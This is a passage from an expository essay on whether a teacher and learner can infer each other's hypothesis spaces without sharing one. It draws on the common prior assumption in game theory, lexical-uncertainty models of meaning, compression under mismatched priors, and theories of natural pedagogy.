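Systems built for schools also rely on lists. *AdaTutor* (2026) represents a simulated student by a set of skills, each of which the student has mastered, has not mastered or has misunderstood in a known way. Five skills would give 3⁵ = 243 possible students. None of them would have an unlisted misconception, like that of the people who thought a machine's blocks had to spell an English word.

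When a teacher infers a learner's assumptions from a list of possibilities, one precaution is to include an option for learners who fit none of the others. *Do it yourself* describes a procedure for matching children with artificial learners that share their ideas about what makes water rise when an object is put in it. The children answer eight questions, and the procedure considers three theories, based on size, material and mass, along with a fourth option that the child is guessing.

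Suppose each question had two possible answers and a child who held one of the theories followed it nine times out of ten. If seven of her eight answers agreed with a theory, the full set would be about 12 times as likely under that theory as under guessing. If only four agreed, the set would be about 60 times as likely under guessing. The extra entry for guessing would stop the procedure from assigning her a theory she didn't hold.

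But a child with a consistent theory of her own might also agree with each listed theory only about half the time, and the procedure would record her as guessing. Like the low confidence of Bobu and colleagues' robot, the extra entry shows a poor fit but doesn't provide a better explanation. To find the child's theory, someone would have to ask her an open-ended question and understand her answer.

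*Do You Know What I Know?* describes simulations by Yang and Shafto (2017) that compared a learner who received a teacher's examples with one who explored by choosing her own. Teaching was generally better when both teacher and learner had the correct hypothesis space, but its advantage shrank when the learner's space was wrong. The teacher kept choosing examples for a learner with the correct space, while the learner who explored could choose tests suited to her own hypotheses.

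## Does inferring another's hypothesis space require a shared one?

Every method for working out what a teacher or learner assumes starts with a list of possible assumptions. Two people who disagree about the hypotheses may also disagree about what belongs on that list. This worry leads to a regress argument that nobody can infer another person's hypothesis space without already sharing something with them.

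### The regress argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A learner who treats an example as chosen for her has to know which hypotheses the teacher wanted it to rule out.
2. If she doesn't know, she can list several hypothesis spaces he might have in mind, give each a probability, and average over them.
3. A recursive teacher chooses examples by what she will conclude. Her conclusion now depends on her list of spaces, so he has to know that list.
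4. If he doesn't know it, he can put probabilities on several possible lists, but then she has to know his list of lists.
5. The same problem returns at every further level. Wherever they stop, they must already share something that neither of them inferred.

Step 3 is true only of a teacher who reasons that far about the learner. A teacher who simulates a literal learner and stops there never consults her list, so it doesn't matter whether he knows what is on it.

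In the example of the machine with three blocks, h1 means that only A works and h2 means that A and B both work. If every teacher of h2 has overlooked h1 and the learner knows this, she expects such a teacher to show A half the time, so when she sees A she correctly gives h2 a probability of 1/3. She can do this even though she has three hypotheses, the teacher has two, and he doesn't know what she is thinking.

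The learner doesn't need to share the teacher's hypothesis space. She does need a list of possible teachers that includes her actual teacher, and she has to get that list from somewhere. The teacher may not need a list of possible learners.

### The common prior assumption

Economists faced the same regress when they began studying games in which players lack information about each other. A bidder at an auction cares what a rival will pay, what the rival expects the bidder to pay, and so on. In 1967 John Harsanyi introduced a compact way to describe such games. He gave each player a *type*, which specifies what she knows and believes, including her beliefs about the other players' types. Nearly all later work adds the *common prior assumption*, that all players start from the same probability distribution over all the possibilities and each updates it on her own information. Hadfield-Menell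 and colleagues also make this assumption in their cooperative game.

Under this assumption, people can differ only because they have learned different things. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who share a prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

Critics reply that people openly disagree all the time. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own preferences but not that they have their own probabilities, even though the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

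Another objection is that the assumption may be meaningless. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, argued that anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world must also accept equilibrium in games. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) considers two readings of the model behind this claim. If the model only describes the players' current beliefs, the earlier stage at which they shared a prior is meaningless. Gul calls the other reading, in which that stage is real, "distinctively non-Bayesian". The difficulty is easy to see with a tutor and a pupil, who never held identical beliefs before having different childhoods.

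In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) try to preserve the assumption by restating it for situations that have no earlier stage. They and others found that whether a common prior exists depends on the players' present beliefs, specifically on whether they could knowingly disagree about the expected value of some quantity.

*Why Common Priors* (Hanson, 2001) argues that two Bayesians must have the same priors if both think the process that produced those priors could just as easily have swapped them. A tutor and pupil with different priors must therefore also disagree about how they came to have them. This gives a reason for priors to match, but it relies on higher-level agreement about their origins.

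The most useful result for teaching is in Lipman (1995), *Approximately Common Priors*. Suppose two people have different priors, but each gives some probability to everything the other considers possible. Then for any finite number of levels of belief about belief, there is a model with a common prior that matches each person's beliefs exactly up to that level. Lipman calls the common prior assumption "essentially irrelevant" for questions that depend on only finitely many levels.

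A difference in priors alone is therefore not much of an obstacle to mutual understanding. In the earlier example of mismatched priors, the recursive learner could have kept her own prior and still reached the right odds if she had known what the teacher assumed. However, Lipman's result applies only when both people consider the same possibilities, so it does not cover mismatched hypothesis spaces.

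### Uncertainty about what words mean

Models of conversation show what happens when a listener is unsure of something earlier models took for granted. *Reasoning about literal meanings*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of someone who asks whether Anne, Bob or both came to a party. If "Anne" means only that Anne came, then the answers "Anne" and "Anne or both" are true in exactly the same situations. Yet "Anne or both" suggests that the speaker isn't sure about Bob. A recursive listener who starts from these literal meanings has no basis for distinguishing the two answers.

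*Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2016) solves such problems by adding *lexical uncertainty*. The model's listener considers several dictionaries the speaker might be using, works out how a speaker with each would talk, and averages the results.

A simplified calculation with two invented dictionaries illustrates this. In the broad dictionary, "Anne" means that Anne came, with or without Bob, and in the narrow one it means that she came alone. The speaker knows that Anne came alone, knows that both came, or knows that Anne came but not whether Bob did. The listener considers these three cases equally likely. The speaker can say "Anne", "both" or "Anne or both", and α is 1.

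| Dictionaries considered | Speaker's words | Anne alone | Both | Unsure about Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad only | "Anne" | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| Broad only | "Anne or both" | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| Broad or narrow, equally likely | "Anne" | 0.641 | 0.103 | 0.256 |
| Broad or narrow, equally likely | "Anne or both" | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.556 |

The phrases come apart because an unsure speaker with the narrow dictionary can't truthfully say "Anne" and has to use the longer phrase.

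The listener no longer has to know the speaker's dictionary, but she must consider the right dictionaries and give them sensible probabilities. If speakers use only the broad dictionary, then after hearing "Anne" she gives "Anne alone" a probability of 0.641 when it should be 0.417. The shared assumption has moved up one level, from the meanings of words to the range of meanings they might have, as step 4 of the regress predicts.

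Halpern and Kets (2012) show in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* that people with a common prior can still agree to disagree if they interpret the same statement differently.

### How close is close enough?

Errors at higher levels may hardly matter, although the regress argument treats errors at every level as equally serious. Suppose the learner with the three blocks thinks that half the teachers of h2 have overlooked h1, when the true share is 60 per cent. After seeing A, she gives h2 a probability of 0.273 instead of the correct 0.286.

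Now suppose she is right that the share is half. The teachers who know about h1 also know that she allows for the others, but they believe she puts the share at 60 per cent. They therefore show A 22.2 per cent of the time, while she expects 21.4 per cent. This mistake, one level further up, changes the correct probability of h2 by only 0.002, compared with 0.013 for the mistake about the share itself.

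Errors don't always shrink like this. In the example of mismatched priors, further rounds of reasoning increased the learner's error. But *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues against supposing that "anything can happen" once people's priors differ. For example, Ziv Hellman has extended Aumann's theorem to people whose priors are within ε of each other on a suitable measure. If their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities are also within ε of each other.

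In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) calculated how many bits a sender needs to convey one of a set of messages when she and the receiver give the messages different probabilities. Their probabilities for any message differ by at most a factor of g, and the sender knows g.

If the speaker and listener shared a prior, she could say "seventeen" to mean the seventeenth most likely message. But if he ranks first a message that she ranks last, his numbers for all the other messages are off by one, and he misunderstands nearly everything. Juba and colleagues instead give the pair a dictionary in which each string of bits can stand for several messages. She sends the shortest string for which her message is, by her probabilities, more than g² times as likely as any other message the string could stand for. He picks whichever of the string's possible messages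 he finds most likely. He is always right because his probability for any message differs from hers by at most a factor of g, so her intended message is still the most likely by his probabilities.

The average length of what she sends is at most

H(p) + 2 log₂ g + 2 bits

where H(p), the entropy of her probabilities, is roughly what she would need if the two of them agreed exactly. A disagreement by a factor of 2 adds 2 bits and a factor of 1,000 adds about 20, besides the constant. Each doubling of the gap costs two more bits.

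Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, prove that this extra length is nearly unavoidable if the receiver must never make a mistake. If he may be wrong with probability ε, it falls to log₂ g + log₂(1/ε) + 1. For a gap of 1,000 and one error in ten, that is about 14 bits, compared with 22 for the error-free scheme. If he can also tell the sender when to stop, the extra length is about the relative entropy of the two sets of probabilities, which is never more than log₂ g.

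This is a strong reply to the regress argument because the sender chooses a string that works for every receiver within the gap, without trying to predict what the receiver believes. *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (Haramaty and Sudan, 2012) gives a clear example of the regress. A sender and a receiver have ranked the same films, and both know that no film's positions in the two rankings differ by more than two places. The sender wants to tell the receiver her favourite. He knows it is in his top three, but she knows only that those three are in her top five. He knows only that her top five are in his top seven, and so on until every film is included.

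They need only the start of this sequence if they share a random dictionary. She needs a string that distinguishes her favourite from the other four films in her top five. Juba and colleagues' reasoning implies that this takes at most four bits on average, however many films there are. He then looks through his top three for the film that matches the string.

The scheme still requires both people to have the same dictionary, which the proof represents as a shared random string. Haramaty and Sudan call this string a "major" assumption, and note that a real dictionary may be shaped by its users' beliefs, while the proof requires it to be independent of them. Without the random string, one of their schemes needs a number of extra bits proportional to log log N, where N is the number of possible messages. Log log N is only about 5 for a billion messages, but they leave open whether the number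 of extra bits has to depend on N at all.

The copies of the dictionary don't have to match perfectly. In *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness*, Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues (2014) let each bit differ between the copies with some small probability and add error correction. By their formula, messages need to be about 9 per cent longer, apart from a constant, if one bit in a hundred differs, and a little under twice as long if one in ten differs. If the copies are unrelated, the formula puts no limit on message length. For some other tasks, imperfect copies require exponentially more communication than perfect ones.

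None of these results covers a receiver who assigns zero probability to a message that the sender considers possible. In that case no factor g is large enough, and no string will lead the receiver to the message.

### Trying things and checking

In all the schemes with a fixed limit on g, the sender has one chance to be understood. With more chances, two parties can sometimes manage without a common language. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) gives the example of a computer that has to print an image on a printer whose format is unknown. It can try one format after another and check what comes out. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a user who can sense whether it is making progress can reach its goal with any server that could help some user. They also prove that, for goals that have to be reached in a single finite exchange, no strategy works with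 all such servers unless the user can sense progress.

A learner with the real machine in front of her can check in the same way, by putting block B on it. A teacher can check by asking questions, as in the quizzing method of Dasgupta and colleagues. But the user in these proofs can recognise success from the start. A robot trying to find out what a person wants can't, because it doesn't know what counts as success. It has to rely on the person's reactions, which also need interpreting.

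Trial and error can also take a very long time. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, discuss a server that ignores any user who doesn't begin with the right password. A 20-bit password has over a million possible values, and in general no user can do much better than trying them all.

The search is much faster if the two sides have similar ideas about how to communicate. Juba and Sudan have the server assign probabilities to the ways users might approach it, and the user assign probabilities to the approaches a typical server would accept. They measure the overlap by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each approach and adding these up. If the user gives three approaches 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the server gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. They prove that the time needed is at most polynomial in the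 server's own typical time divided by this overlap. Even a small overlap is useful, but the theorem gives no limit on the time if there is none.

The universal strategy of Goldreich and colleagues succeeds without any such overlap because it eventually tries every possible interpretation of the server, including the right one. By contrast, the uncertainty-aware teachers of Huang and colleagues considered only four models of the robot, and a person teaching a child can hardly consider every possible misunderstanding.

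### What people have in common before a lesson

Human teachers and learners usually bring some expectations to teaching. Csibra and Gergely (2011), in *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation*, propose that evolution has prepared people to pass on knowledge by communicating. According to Mattos and Hinzen (2015), in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, this *natural pedagogy* has three elements: infants notice signals, such as eye contact, that someone is addressing them; they expect that person to refer to something; and they assume that what they learn about it applies to things of that kind in general.

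An adult can therefore teach a general fact with one example. Scientific American's *Are Infants Born Prepared For Learning?* compares this to telling a child that "airplanes fly" rather than that one plane is flying. The child doesn't need to generalize from many planes or work out what the adult assumes about her. *Meaning as mentalization* (2024) describes the signals as working rather like a code, through evolved procedures based on trust. If this is right, the regress stops at a disposition the child was born with.

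The theory is controversial. In *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, Heyes describes its central claim as being that infants genetically inherit a package of biases and skills that make them receptive to teaching. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) argues that the evidence for such a package is unsound. For instance, infants attend to eye contact but don't consistently prefer a direct gaze to an averted one. The paper argues instead that more general social dispositions make infants receptive to teaching.

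Either account could explain why a parent and child share some expectations before a lesson begins. Neither gives a reason to think a person and a robot would share them, since a robot has no human ancestors and no childhood. Its designers have to supply the expectations, or it has to learn them from how people behave. Even between people, this common background mainly helps a learner recognise that someone is teaching and that the lesson is general. It didn't help the adults in the block-machine experiment decide whether to think about combinations of blocks or about English words.

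### What recursion can create

The strict version of the regress argument fails because teacher and learner don't need identical hypothesis spaces or agreement at every level. A learner can understand a teacher whose space differs from hers, and a sender can allow for a range of receivers with modest overhead.

Inference still requires something weaker than a shared hypothesis space. The learner can interpret the teacher's choices correctly only if her list of ways he might choose includes something close to the way he actually does. Recursive reasoning can't add this to her list, because more levels only recombine ideas she already has. For example, she can consider a teacher who has overlooked h1 only if she has thought of h1 and of teachers who overlook things.

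Recursion can, however, create agreement about what an example means. If the pair with the three blocks consider the same three hypotheses, their reasoning leads them to use A for "only A" and B for "both A and B" without being told to. *Joint inference in pragmatic reasoning* similarly claims that reasoning about a speaker's intentions partly determines what her words mean. In both cases, the possible meanings exist before the reasoning begins.

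Two people who start with nearly the same information can't always reach agreement by reasoning alone. Canonne and colleagues cite a theorem by Witsenhausen about two people who hold slightly different copies of one random string. Unless one of them sends something to the other, they can't each compute a fair coin toss from their own copy and be certain that the results match.
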